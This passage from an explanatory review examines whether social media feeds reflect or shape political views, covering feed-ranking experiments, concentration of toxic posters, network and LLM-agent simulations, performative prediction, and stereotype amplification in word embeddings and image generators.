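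The platforms also differ in how much politics they show. About half of the posts in Gauthier and colleagues' sample from X were political, compared with 14% of what the comparison group saw on Facebook in 2020. A change in ranking therefore affects much more political content on X. People also hold some opinions more firmly than others. Most Americans have felt the same way about the two parties for years, but they had far less time to make up their minds about Zelensky or a new criminal investigation. It isn't surprising that seven weeks of different posts changed their opinions on these newer subjects but not their feelings about the parties.

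The lasting influence of earlier use may partly explain why Meta's experiments found no effect, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest, but it can't be the whole explanation. The people in Piccardi and colleagues' study were already using X's algorithmic feed, and they still became warmer towards the other party when the hostile posts disappeared, so earlier exposure evidently hadn't fixed their feelings permanently. Switching to a chronological feed may be a poor way to remove what makes people hostile, because they still see the same accounts.

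Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a company changed the ranking for everybody, because the change would also reach phones and would give politicians and other prominent users less reason to post insults. The second reason matters because experiments on individual users leave posters' incentives unchanged. Nobody has yet tested such a change on a whole platform. The experiments so far show only that the feed does more than reveal its users' opinions. With the same users and largely the same supply of posts, a different selection can change what some people think about politics and, slightly, how they feel about their opponents.

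## How far what platforms show matches what people think

Clegg's claim that Facebook holds up a mirror to society is partly a claim about accuracy. Researchers can check that accuracy without knowing whether Facebook changed anyone's politics, by comparing what a platform shows with what people say when asked directly. The two can differ because the people who post are unusual, because the ranking favours some of their posts, or because readers misjudge what they see.

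### Who writes the posts

On the discussion site Reddit, 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months, and those accounts wrote a third of everything on the site. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures from an earlier analysis. The figures imply that these accounts wrote, on average, about 16 times as much as other active accounts. The paper also cites a finding that 1% of Reddit's communities produced 74% of the conflict on the site.

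That third of Reddit's content includes everything these accounts wrote, most of it presumably harmless, so it doesn't mean that a third of Reddit is toxic. Some of the concentration also arises because people who write more have more chances to post something toxic. If one comment in a thousand were toxic, whoever wrote it, someone who wrote 1,000 comments would have a 63% chance of posting at least one toxic comment, and someone who wrote ten would have a 1% chance. The accounts that ever posted something toxic would be mostly prolific ones, even though they were no nastier than the rest.

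The 3.1% also depends on what counts as toxic. It is the share of accounts that have posted at least one comment that, according to Google's software, nine people in ten would find severely toxic. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to five in ten, the share rose to 33.1%.

Hostile users also have larger audiences. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) linked survey answers to more than nine million posts from 2019 to 2021. By its estimates, a user of average hostility wrote about 420 posts and had about 220 followers, while a user 1.5 standard deviations above average wrote about 900 and had about 370. Hostile users were also more interested in politics and knew more about it, so many of them were probably close followers of the news rather than people trolling out of boredom. Even a chronological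 feed would give hostile users more than their share of space, because they post more and have more followers.

### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured how much ranking adds to this. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants read both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said how angry the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the tweet attacked the author's opponents.

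Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38% of those in the chronological set. For anger, the figures were 62% and 52%. The algorithm made the feed more hostile, but most of the hostility would have been there without it. The researchers note that this comparison may understate ranking's long-run effect, because the algorithm also influences whom users follow and what people post.

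The algorithm still showed people their opponents' tweets, which made up 16% of the political tweets it chose and 11% of those in the chronological feed. But after reading the tweets the algorithm chose, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. This effect is much larger than the lasting effects other researchers found when they changed people's feeds for weeks or months, probably because it was an immediate reaction to single tweets.

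Participants liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

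Participants seem to have objected to hostility mainly when it was aimed at them, which supports Williams's view that the demand for partisan material comes from users. But they had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so they may have seen few polite tweets from the other side. The researchers also tried choosing the less hostile tweets whenever a participant rated several equally. This greatly reduced hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the participant's own side, so participants would apparently have accepted a calmer feed even if they didn't ask for one.

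### Replies and values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares feeds with people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), 715 American users of X installed a browser extension in September and October 2024. It recorded their algorithmic feed and their feed of followed accounts. The users also filled in a psychological questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and the researchers scored the posts for the same values.

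The accounts people chose to follow mostly matched their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a first-person account of the study, reports that the algorithm was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It was most likely to demote posts about looking after people, being dependable and protecting nature.

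The researchers trace the mismatch to replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but often replied to posts they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions, according to 404 Media, but X's algorithm gave them much more weight. In the weights X published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If those weights still applied and all other interactions were likes, replies would have made up about two-thirds of the total weight. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the finding too broadly when it says people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which was true of replies but not of likes.

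Epstein and colleagues observed the feeds without changing the weight on replies, so something other than that weight might explain the mismatch. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts. Conservatives tend to stress tradition and security, so an algorithm that favoured their posts for any reason would match Democrats' values less well than Republicans'. The posts promoted to Democrats were in fact more than four times as misaligned with their values as those promoted to Republicans. But favouring conservatives wouldn't explain why Republicans' feeds also clashed with their values, whereas the weight on replies could explain both findings.

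X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, also supports the explanation based on replies. He told users that the program's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to make people angry. In July 2026 X made predicted replies count 15 times as much when the post came from a friend, and Bier said this cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. His figure is an executive's statement, not a published measurement. If it's accurate, the same users got a much calmer feed because X changed how its program treated their replies.

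### Which preference is real?

X's feed apparently reflected people's behavior quite well but their values poorly. One could argue that behavior is better evidence of what people want, because they give survey answers that make them look good. For example, someone who says they want thoughtful journalism but spends the evening reading insults arguably prefers reading insults.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults clearly distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. But their answers also reflected their views on what other people ought to see. A stated preference can therefore be partly a civic opinion, and a person may sincerely believe that a feed should put certain posts first without wanting to read them regularly.

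Behaviour reveals a preference, however, only if the person knows what they are choosing. A user who replies to an infuriating post is trying to answer it, and may not know that the reply will bring more posts like it. A choice between whole feeds would be better evidence. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, in which people set how much weight a feed should give to different values. Participants could build feeds that reflected those values, and these feeds differed substantially from the ones based on engagement.

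These experiments don't show whether people would keep using such a feed for months. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own tests, in which people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking than with the chronological one. Yet when Stray and colleagues made X's feed less hostile, people spent slightly more time on the site.

People's engagement and their stated values both reflect real preferences. Engagement predicts what will provoke a reaction from someone, while their stated values are a better guide to what they would choose after thinking about it. Williams argues that platforms give people what they want, but a feed full of posts that people can't resist answering doesn't show that they want those posts. Such a feed can also mislead other readers, who see the quarrel but not that most of the people in it would have preferred less of it.

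### What readers conclude about other people

Van Bavel compares social media to a funhouse mirror and argues that readers of a feed see only a small part of what most people believe. This does little harm if readers allow for it, so Lee and colleagues tested whether they do. In three surveys of 1,090 Americans, they explained how the Reddit researchers had defined severe toxicity and asked what share of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment. The average guess was about 41%, but the actual figure was 3.1%. Participants also thought that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, but an earlier study had found 8.5%.

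Participants had understood the question. One group looked at 20 real comments and was good at telling which ones the software had classified as severely toxic, but nearly all of them still overestimated how many accounts wrote such comments. The size of the error depends on the definition of toxic. Under the loosest definition, the true figure is 33% of accounts, and the average guess is only 8 points too high.

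Lee and colleagues suggest that people notice how much toxic content there is and assume that it comes from many authors. As evidence, they point out that participants guessed that toxic accounts wrote 38% of Reddit's content, close to the actual 33%. But that figure covers everything those accounts wrote, most of which was presumably not toxic. Participants also guessed that about 38% of accounts were toxic, so they may have come close by luck, by assuming that toxic accounts post as much as others.

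It's also unclear whether social media caused the mistake. People overestimate the size of small groups in general, and news coverage of online abuse may make it seem more common. If feeds were the main cause, heavy users should make larger errors, but the time people spent on Reddit or on social media made no detectable difference. In experiments that changed people's exposure, those who left Facebook in 2020 didn't come to think politics was less polarised, and Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings didn't change people's estimates of support for political violence. Farrell is right that people have a distorted picture of the public, but these results don't show that they would have a better one without social media.

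*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that reading posts misleads people. During political controversies in 2020, the researchers used software to find angry and calm tweets as people posted them. Within 15 minutes, they messaged the writers to ask how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets, without the writers' names, and guessed how the writers had felt. In three studies, readers overestimated the writers' outrage by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but didn't overestimate their happiness. Readers who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, although the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

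The readers may not have been entirely wrong. Authors who answered a message from Yale may have been calmer than those who ignored it, or may have played down their anger. They may also have written more angrily than they felt, because outrage earns approval from their own side. In that case the readers understood the tweets correctly, but the tweets exaggerated their authors' anger.

Brady and colleagues then made two artificial feeds. The people who wrote the tweets in the two feeds had reported equal outrage, but one feed contained tweets that readers tended to misjudge. People who saw that feed thought the whole network was more outraged, and in a further experiment they also thought it was more extreme, more hostile to the other party and more accepting of outrage. These effects are on people's beliefs about others, not on their own opinions, so a survey of political attitudes would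 not detect them.

Beliefs about how many users post toxic content can affect how people see their country. Lee and colleagues gave some participants two paragraphs explaining that few users do this, while others read about the history of Reddit. Those who read the correction felt better and saw less moral decline in America. They were also more likely to realise that other people wanted less harmful content too. The correction didn't change their general cynicism or trust in human nature. It's uncertain how much of the effect would last, because the text told them outright that most people never share toxic content, and any good news might improve someone's mood for a few minutes.

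### Hostile online and offline

Some people really are hostile online, even if readers overestimate how many, but social media may not have made them that way. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) tested the popular theory that people behave worse online because they can't see whom they are hurting. Its eight studies, with 8,434 participants, found little support for the theory. The people who were hostile in online discussions were mostly driven by a desire for status, and they were just as hostile face to face. Online discussions seem worse partly because more people can see what these individuals do. Six people might hear an insult at a family dinner, but thousands can see the same insult on X.

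*Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 30 countries and 15,202 people. In every country, people who said they were hostile online also said they were hostile offline, and the link was very strong (a standardised coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match). People also encountered more online hostility in countries that were less democratic and less economically equal. People in Sweden, for example, reported much less of it than people in Turkey, although much the same platforms are available in both countries.

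This is good evidence for the revelation account, but it doesn't rule out a causal one. If going online made everyone twice as hostile as they were in person, online and offline hostility would still be perfectly correlated, because the people who were most hostile in person would also be the most hostile online. Bor and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have become radicalised online and then grown hostile offline as well. Their study relies on people's own reports of their behaviour, so it can't identify those who are nastier online than they realise.

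Online political hostility depends on events as well as on people's fixed traits. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, followed Twitter through the 2020 American election year and attributed every major shift in hostility to events offline. Those events drew in users who had not been prone to hostility before, and the most hostile and like-minded networks magnified the reaction.

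Bor and Petersen's findings are often easier to reconcile with Van Bavel's than they seem. The hostile people on a feed can be just as hostile offline and still be far fewer than the feed suggests.

### When an accurate picture changes what people do

Accurate information about other people's opinions can also change a society. The economist Timur Kuran explained how in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He uses "preference falsification" to mean publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold because of how others might react to the truth. If many people do this, each of them sees little open dissent and underestimates how many others agree with them. Kuran used the idea to explain why communist governments in eastern Europe collapsed so suddenly and unexpectedly in 1989.

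In a hypothetical town, ten people privately oppose their government. Anna will say so whatever happens. Ben and Carla will each speak out only after seeing two others do it. The fourth person needs to see three others, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth will never speak out. Anna complains alone, nobody joins in, and the government looks popular. But if a platform shows them all one dissenter in another town, Ben and Carla have seen two people speak out, including Anna, so they do too. The fourth person has then seen four dissenters and joins in, and soon everyone but the tenth has spoken out.

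The platform in this example only revealed opinions people already held, which fits the revelation account. Nobody changed their mind about the government. But eight of the nine would have stayed silent without the platform, so the causal account is right about the protest.

Leonardo Bursztyn and Georgy Egorov, two of the researchers who studied VK in Russia, tested a similar effect with Stefano Fiorin in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Shortly before the 2016 American election, they recruited people in states that Donald Trump was almost certain to win and offered each person extra money for allowing a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. About half accepted when they believed their decision would stay private, but only about a third did when they knew that somebody might find out, so a good many people were apparently hiding a view they held.

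The researchers told another group beforehand that Trump was practically certain to win their state. People in that group were about as willing to accept the offer when others might find out as when the decision was private. The forecast hadn't made them noticeably more willing in private, so it seems to have changed what they would admit to rather than what they thought. After Trump won, the gap between public and private decisions also disappeared among people who hadn't seen the forecast. In a separate experiment, people were less inclined to punish someone for openly supporting a xenophobic cause if such views were popular where that person lived.

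This supports Williams's claim that learning how popular a view is can make it normal to express it. But the participants got their information from researchers and an election, not from a social media feed, and the decision involved very little money. The experiment shows the mechanism exists, but not how often social media triggers it.

The mechanism also works when the information is false. In the example of the ten dissenters, a fake account in the other town would have had the same effect as a real one. A feed that exaggerates how many people hold a hostile view could encourage people who hold it to speak out, and lead moderates to think they are outnumbered and keep quiet, as Haidt fears. The moderates' silence would then make the feed even less representative.

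A platform can also make people more reluctant to express a view by showing them how many others object to it. Bursztyn and colleagues used this to explain why VK didn't lead more Russians to openly admit disliking other ethnic groups.

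## Network models and simulations

A feed can misrepresent a population even if nobody ranks it, nobody lies and everyone posts equally often, because some people have more contacts than others. Network models let researchers work out the effects of these connections alone, before any algorithm chooses what people see.

### Why people's contacts aren't typical

Suppose everyone in a network lists their contacts, and someone combines the lists. Each person appears once for every contact they have, so a person with nine contacts appears nine times. The people on the combined list therefore have more contacts, on average, than the people in the network. Sociologists call this the friendship paradox.

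If k is the number of contacts a person has, the combined list has Σk entries. Adding up the contacts of everyone on it counts each person's k contacts k times, which gives Σk². The average for a contact is therefore Σk²/Σk. If μ is the mean of k and σ² is its variance, the mean of k² is μ² + σ², so

Average contacts of a contact = (μ² + σ²)/μ = μ + σ²/μ

The two averages are equal only if everyone has the same number of contacts.

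In a network of ten people, one person, the hub, knows the other nine, who know only the hub. The mean number of contacts is 18/10 = 1.8 and the variance is 5.76, so the average contact has 1.8 + 5.76/1.8 = 5.0 contacts. How common a view looks in this network depends on who holds it. If only the hub holds it, 10% of the people do, but the other nine see it in all their contacts. If only one of the nine holds it, the other eight see it in none of theirs.

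Contacts give a distorted picture of how common a view is, on average, only if people who hold it have more or fewer contacts than others. A view's share of the combined list is its share of the population multiplied by its holders' average number of contacts, divided by the average for everyone. Here that is 0.1 × 9/1.8, or 50%. If holders had the average 1.8 contacts, it would be 10%.

In *The Distortion Is Inherent in the Signal* (2025), a response to Farrell's essay on malformed publics, Cosma Shalizi argues that well-connected people on social media are unusual. A few users write most of the posts and a few have most of the followers, and he would be astonished if these weren't often the same people. He adds that people who write a great deal tend to have odd preoccupations. So even if a platform's owner never interfered, feeds would mostly reflect what he calls "a comparatively small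 number of weirdos".

Shalizi didn't have figures for the link between posting and followers, but the study of American Twitter users by Rasmussen and colleagues provides some. Markedly hostile users posted more and had more followers than users of average hostility. Multiplying posts by followers gives them roughly 3.6 times as many appearances in chronological feeds.

Design still matters in this argument. Shalizi notes that platforms made following one-way and nearly effortless. If people had to type every intended reader's name each time they posted, few would have even a hundred followers. But he thinks an automated mailing list, which dates from the 1980s, would be enough to distort people's picture of the public. That is a good reason not to attribute all of the distortion to ranking. It also means the argument can't by itself explain why politics would have become worse in the 2010s,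 unless the deciding factor is how many people joined.

### An internet without engagement algorithms

Farrell and Shalizi made a related argument in 2024, in *Bias, Skew, and Search Engines Are Sufficient to Explain Online Toxicity*. They imagine an internet that stayed as it was in about 2012, with user-written posts and an old-fashioned search engine, but no program that learns what each person responds to. People use it to look for material that supports something they already want to believe, which Dan Williams calls rationalisations. The search engine ranks pages higher when many others link to them, so a popular rationalisation becomes easier to find, and more people then link to it.

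In their model, one dissatisfied person goes looking each day. With probability ρ, this person joins an existing group, and the chance of joining any particular group is proportional to its size. Otherwise they start a group of their own. In the long run, the share of groups with k members is

p_k = α Γ(k) Γ(α + 1) / Γ(k + α + 1), with α = 1/ρ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If ρ is 2/3, 60% of groups have a single member. Only about one group in 750 has 100 members or more, but those groups contain 13% of all the people. If better search raises ρ to 9/10, groups of that size contain 63%.

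Before the web, people could mostly find only nearby groups. If a million searchers live in 1,000 separate communities of 1,000 people, no group can grow beyond its own community. Unconventional beliefs then stay scattered and, Farrell and Shalizi suggest, may partly cancel each other out. With search, many more dissatisfied people end up in a few huge groups whose members share the same beliefs. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that something like today's misinformation would probably have developed even without engagement algorithms.

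A reader of Farrell's blog asked why unpersonalised search wouldn't show people as much evidence against their views as for them. A creationist who looks up evolution, for example, will find plenty of biology. The model rules this out by assuming that searchers want support for their views and ignore other evidence.

Nathan Matias, who studies online communities, made broader objections, which Farrell describes in his reply. Matias said that "toxicity" has no agreed definition, and that discussing polarisation and group size can be a way to avoid talking about racism, sexism and inequality. He also thought the model was misleadingly simple and should draw on more empirical work. Farrell accepted the point about "toxicity" and said it would be fair to call his and Shalizi's framework severely limited empirically, but not unfounded, because it builds on research in psychology. He denied Matias's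 claim that the article assumes large groups are less toxic than small ones. He and Shalizi argue the opposite, because a large group can sustain an alternative reality that an isolated eccentric can't.

The model shows that search and linking could be enough to produce large groups with false beliefs, but nobody has measured ρ, which is a serious limitation. The paper also doesn't claim that algorithms contributed nothing. The model doesn't support the revelation account either. In the model, people are dissatisfied before they search, but without search many of them would have accepted the conventional view or invented a theory of their own. The web therefore produces a shared belief, even though no program ranks anything by engagement.

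Farrell and Shalizi also think a different interface could do better. They cite research that found Wikipedia articles are better, on average, when their editors disagree sharply about politics. Wikipedia's editors have to agree on one text, so they can't simply leave and join people who already share their views.

### A platform with 500 simulated users

Researchers can build a small artificial platform and observe what develops, since they can't rerun the history of a real one. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 users played by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a persona based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, with an age, income, religion and party, to which the model added an occupation and hobbies. The simulation ran for 10,000 steps, during which randomly chosen users could write a post about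 a news headline, repost someone else's post or follow another user.

Three familiar problems appeared. On average, about 92% of follow links were within the same political group (an index of −0.84, where −1 means that all links are within groups and 0 means an even split). The most popular 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers and reposts, but the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.09, and in one of the five runs they almost vanished. The evidence that extreme users were amplified is therefore much less secure than the evidence for the other two results.

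Larooij and Törnberg attribute these results to the way reposts build the network. Users discover new accounts mainly through reposts, so partisan reposting determines who gains followers, and those followers then see and repost more of the same. Their description of this as happening without recommendation algorithms isn't quite right, because half of each ten-post timeline came from accounts the user didn't follow, and the program favoured posts with many reposts. Only one of the six remedies they tried, showing these posts newest first, removed that ranking.

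| Remedy | Links within political groups | Concentration of attention | Advantage of extreme users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show posts from strangers newest first | No reduction | Much lower | Larger |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Lower | No measurable change |
| Favour posts from the other side | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | Slightly fewer | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
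| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Slightly higher | Little change |

The first row is the fairest test of a platform without ranking. Like-minded clusters still formed, and extreme users gained a larger advantage, perhaps because their posts stood out more. But the most popular user's count fell from about 203 followers to 56, so ranking had caused much of the concentration of attention. On this evidence, connecting people is enough to produce clusters, but how unequally attention is distributed depends heavily on the platform's design.

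Larooij and Törnberg made each remedy stronger than a company plausibly would, and they treat the results as upper limits on what that remedy could achieve. They are upper limits only if real users would respond as the simulated ones did. Larooij and Törnberg also measured who followed and reposted whom, rather than whether anyone's opinions changed, so the simulation is about what a platform displays.

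### Whose stereotypes are these?

The clusters may come from the language model instead of the platform. A model trained on a lot of text about political division might simulate a Republican who never follows a Democrat, even though many real Republicans do.

In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) tested six language models on the simpler task of choosing friends for 50 invented Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo best matched the general structure of real friendship networks. It produced 66% fewer friendships across party lines than chance would when it was shown the friendships made so far, and 82% fewer when it wasn't. A study of real Twitter users found 47% fewer links across party lines than chance would produce. GPT-4o, a larger version of the model Larooij and Törnberg used to simulate users, produced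 no friendships across party lines.

When Chang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its choices, it mentioned politics 87% of the time and religion, the next most common reason, 43%. Adding hobbies didn't help, because the model gave "social justice" as an interest to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans. This is a problem for Larooij and Törnberg, whose personas also had hobbies written by a language model. They got similar patterns with two other language models, but that is weak reassurance if language models tend to share a stereotype, and all six in Chang and colleagues' study exaggerated political division. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

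Simulated users can still be useful for some questions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports a simulation in which 13,835 simulated users saw real posts from X. Adding verified news to their feeds increased their engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study of people. Moving such news to the top of the feed had the largest effect of the three changes tested. But matching the direction of the result from the study of people is easier than reproducing how people choose whom to follow over months.

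Simulations that don't use language models avoid the stereotypes. In *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026), simulated users leave a community only when almost everyone around them disagrees. Each departure leaves the remaining members who share that user's view more outnumbered, so more of them leave, and mixed communities can become nearly uniform even though no user was given a preference for uniformity. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025) limits the same mechanism to platforms organised into groups. People who follow individual accounts, as on X, have no single community to leave, so the mechanism can't be used to defend the results of the simulation of 500 users.

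### Results that depend on how people influence each other

To get from clusters to polarised opinions, a model needs a rule for how people respond to a view they don't share. They may move towards that view or away from it. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), calls these responses assimilation and distancing.

A model's assumptions about how people influence each other can reverse its conclusion. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) models platforms that match like-minded people and one that doesn't. Under assimilation, where people move towards the views they encounter, matching is harmful because it preserves moderate divisions and hides them from the people involved. When opposing views can also repel people, and some people are far more influential than others, the platform with no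 matching polarises people most, without any echo chambers.

*What Contributes to Affective Polarization in Networked Online Environments?* (Vedam, Mukerjee and Bhattacharya, 2025) models partisans who react differently to news that favours their own side and news that favours the other. In the model, news spreads more widely through a public evenly divided between the parties than through a lopsided one, and this makes the evenly divided public more hostile.

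The model that Bursztyn and colleagues used for VK assumes assimilation, so in it more time among like-minded people spreads opinions out. Someone who assumed distancing could use much the same network to argue for echo chambers. These models can show that a proposed cause could be sufficient, but only observations of people can show which rule applies. The rule may well differ between a friendly conversation and an exchange of insults on X.

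### When a prediction is right because the feed followed it

A feed can also shape the clicks that its program learns from. Suppose the share of a user's clicks that go to hostile posts is 0.1 plus half the share of hostile posts in the feed. The 0.1 represents clicks on hostile posts that the user would find by searching even if the feed showed none. Each week, the program predicts that the user will click on hostile posts at the same rate as last week, and it sets their share of the feed to that rate.

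If the feed starts with no hostile posts, the hostile share of clicks is 0.1 in the first week, then 0.15, then 0.175. If the feed starts at 0.8, the share falls to 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.275. In both cases it approaches 0.2 and stays there, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. At that point, the feed and the user's clicks are both 20% hostile, and the prediction is exactly right.

The company could truthfully say that the feed matches what this user clicks on. But the share would be 0.1 without hostile posts in the feed, so the feed has produced half of the behaviour it predicts. If the user responded more strongly, with 0.8 in place of 0.5, the two shares would settle at 0.5, and the feed would have produced four-fifths of the behaviour while predicting it just as accurately.

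Computer scientists call it performative prediction when acting on a prediction changes the thing it predicts. They call a prediction stable if it is still the best one for the behaviour that results from using it. A stable prediction needn't describe what people would do if left alone, or what they would prefer.

The company therefore can't tell from accuracy whether its feed reveals users' tastes or helps create them. To find out, it has to show users something other than what it predicts. If it raised the hostile share of the feed from 20% to 30% for some users chosen at random, their share of hostile clicks would rise from 20% to 25%, and the company could work out that the click share rises half as much as the feed share. An outside researcher who has only records of what users saw and clicked faces the same problem.

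### What people learn to post

The click example includes only the reader's response to the feed, but people who write posts respond to it too. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, that people learn from it which posts spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to read. This could happen even if no reader were persuaded of anything.

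It could also explain why feed experiments find so little. Suppose that 10% of posts were hostile before ranking, that 20% are hostile now because people have learned what gets attention, and that ranking raises the share in the feed to 30%. An experiment that moves one user to a chronological feed reduces that user's share from 30% to 20%. It misses the other 10 points because people are still writing the same kinds of posts. This is a kind of spillover, and Clementson thinks it makes mixed findings on persuasion compatible with serious harm. But those findings are also compatible with no harm, so the argument needs evidence about the writers.

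In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady, Molly Crockett and their co-authors followed Twitter users over time and found that people whose outraged posts earned likes and reposts became more likely to express outrage later. They also ran experiments, which make it less likely that users were simply reacting to infuriating news. Users also adapted to how much outrage was normal among the people they followed.

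These users learned how to post, but they may have felt no angrier than before. This kind of learning doesn't require ranking, since followers can reward outrage in a chronological feed. Ranking by engagement can strengthen the effect by showing a rewarded post to more people, who may then reward it further. Munger, in the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, argues that the audience's influence on people who post is by far the largest effect of social media. He bases that conclusion on his own model of supply and demand, and comparing this influence with the other effects would require much better data.

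Writers may also have their own reasons to be negative. The Harvard Gazette's *Does vitriol make you feel special?* (2026) describes research by psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues on people's wish to stand out from their peers. Jackson says negative information is much more varied than positive information, so someone who wants to say something different about a popular film will find more ways to criticise it than to praise it. A platform could therefore become more negative as more people joined the conversation, even if it never ranked anything.

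The best way to separate these explanations would be to change a platform for all its users. X did this in July 2026, when it altered how it counted predicted replies and reportedly showed users far less ragebait. If Clementson is right, people should also have started writing less ragebait in the following months. If the wish to stand out is the main cause, they should have kept writing about as much as before, even though fewer people saw it.

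## AI models compared with the society they learned from

A social media feed shows posts that people wrote, whereas an AI model produces new text or pictures. Its output can be compared with the population and with the material the model learned from, and it may match both, one or neither. The idea of AI as a mirror, which Vallor made popular, works best if the output matches both, as some early results suggested it did.

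### Word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which a program calculates from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) measured whether each occupation was closer to words for women or words for men in an embedding trained on Google News, and compared the results with American employment figures. The measure explained 46% of the variation in women's share of each occupation (on a logarithmic scale), and occupations with equal numbers of men and women were equally close to both sets of words. In embeddings built from the books and magazines of each decade, occupations moved closer to words for women between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women took those jobs.

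*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan found that embeddings trained on large public collections of text reproduced biases known from the Implicit Association Test. The test measures people's mental associations by how quickly they sort words into paired categories. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) quotes the researchers' conclusion that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

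Garg and colleagues also compared how well the embedding matched people's associations and the real workforce. They had ratings from people recruited online of how strongly each occupation is associated with men or women. When they used these ratings and the employment figures together to predict the embedding, only the ratings still helped. Even in this favourable case, the embedding reflected what people thought about occupations more than who worked in them.

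### How a model can exaggerate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found that a model exaggerated some of the gender imbalances in its training data. They trained it to label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking photographs it learned from, but in only 16% of the labels it produced for new ones. For "serving", men's share fell from 40% to 12%. Both differences were much larger than the average exaggeration, which was 5 percentage points across 212 activities. The model exaggerated the imbalance in slightly under half of those activities.

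A model can exaggerate like this simply because its developers reward correct guesses. Suppose 60% of a group answers A to a question and 40% answers B, and a model has to guess each member's answer knowing nothing else about them. If it always guesses A, it is right 60% of the time. If it guesses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The reward therefore favours a model that always answers A, even though 40% of the group answers B. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a similar conflict in simulated surveys, where prompts that match more individual answers can make the overall distribution less accurate.

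The first stage of a language model's training doesn't have this problem, because it rewards accurate probabilities. The model does best by giving A a probability of 60%, and a program that picks answers at random in those proportions will reproduce the group. But most such programs have a setting called temperature, and lowering it makes likely answers even more likely. At zero, the program always picks A. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities, turning 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.36 and 0.16, then rescales them to add up to 1, so it picks A 69% of the time.

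A mismatch can also come from the people who wrote the training material, from later training on human ratings, or from the wording of the prompt, which causes a large part of it. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with the captioned photographs it had learned from. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training photographs but 10% of those in the generated pictures. Averaged over 62 occupations, the model seemed to exaggerate gender imbalances by 12.6 percentage points.

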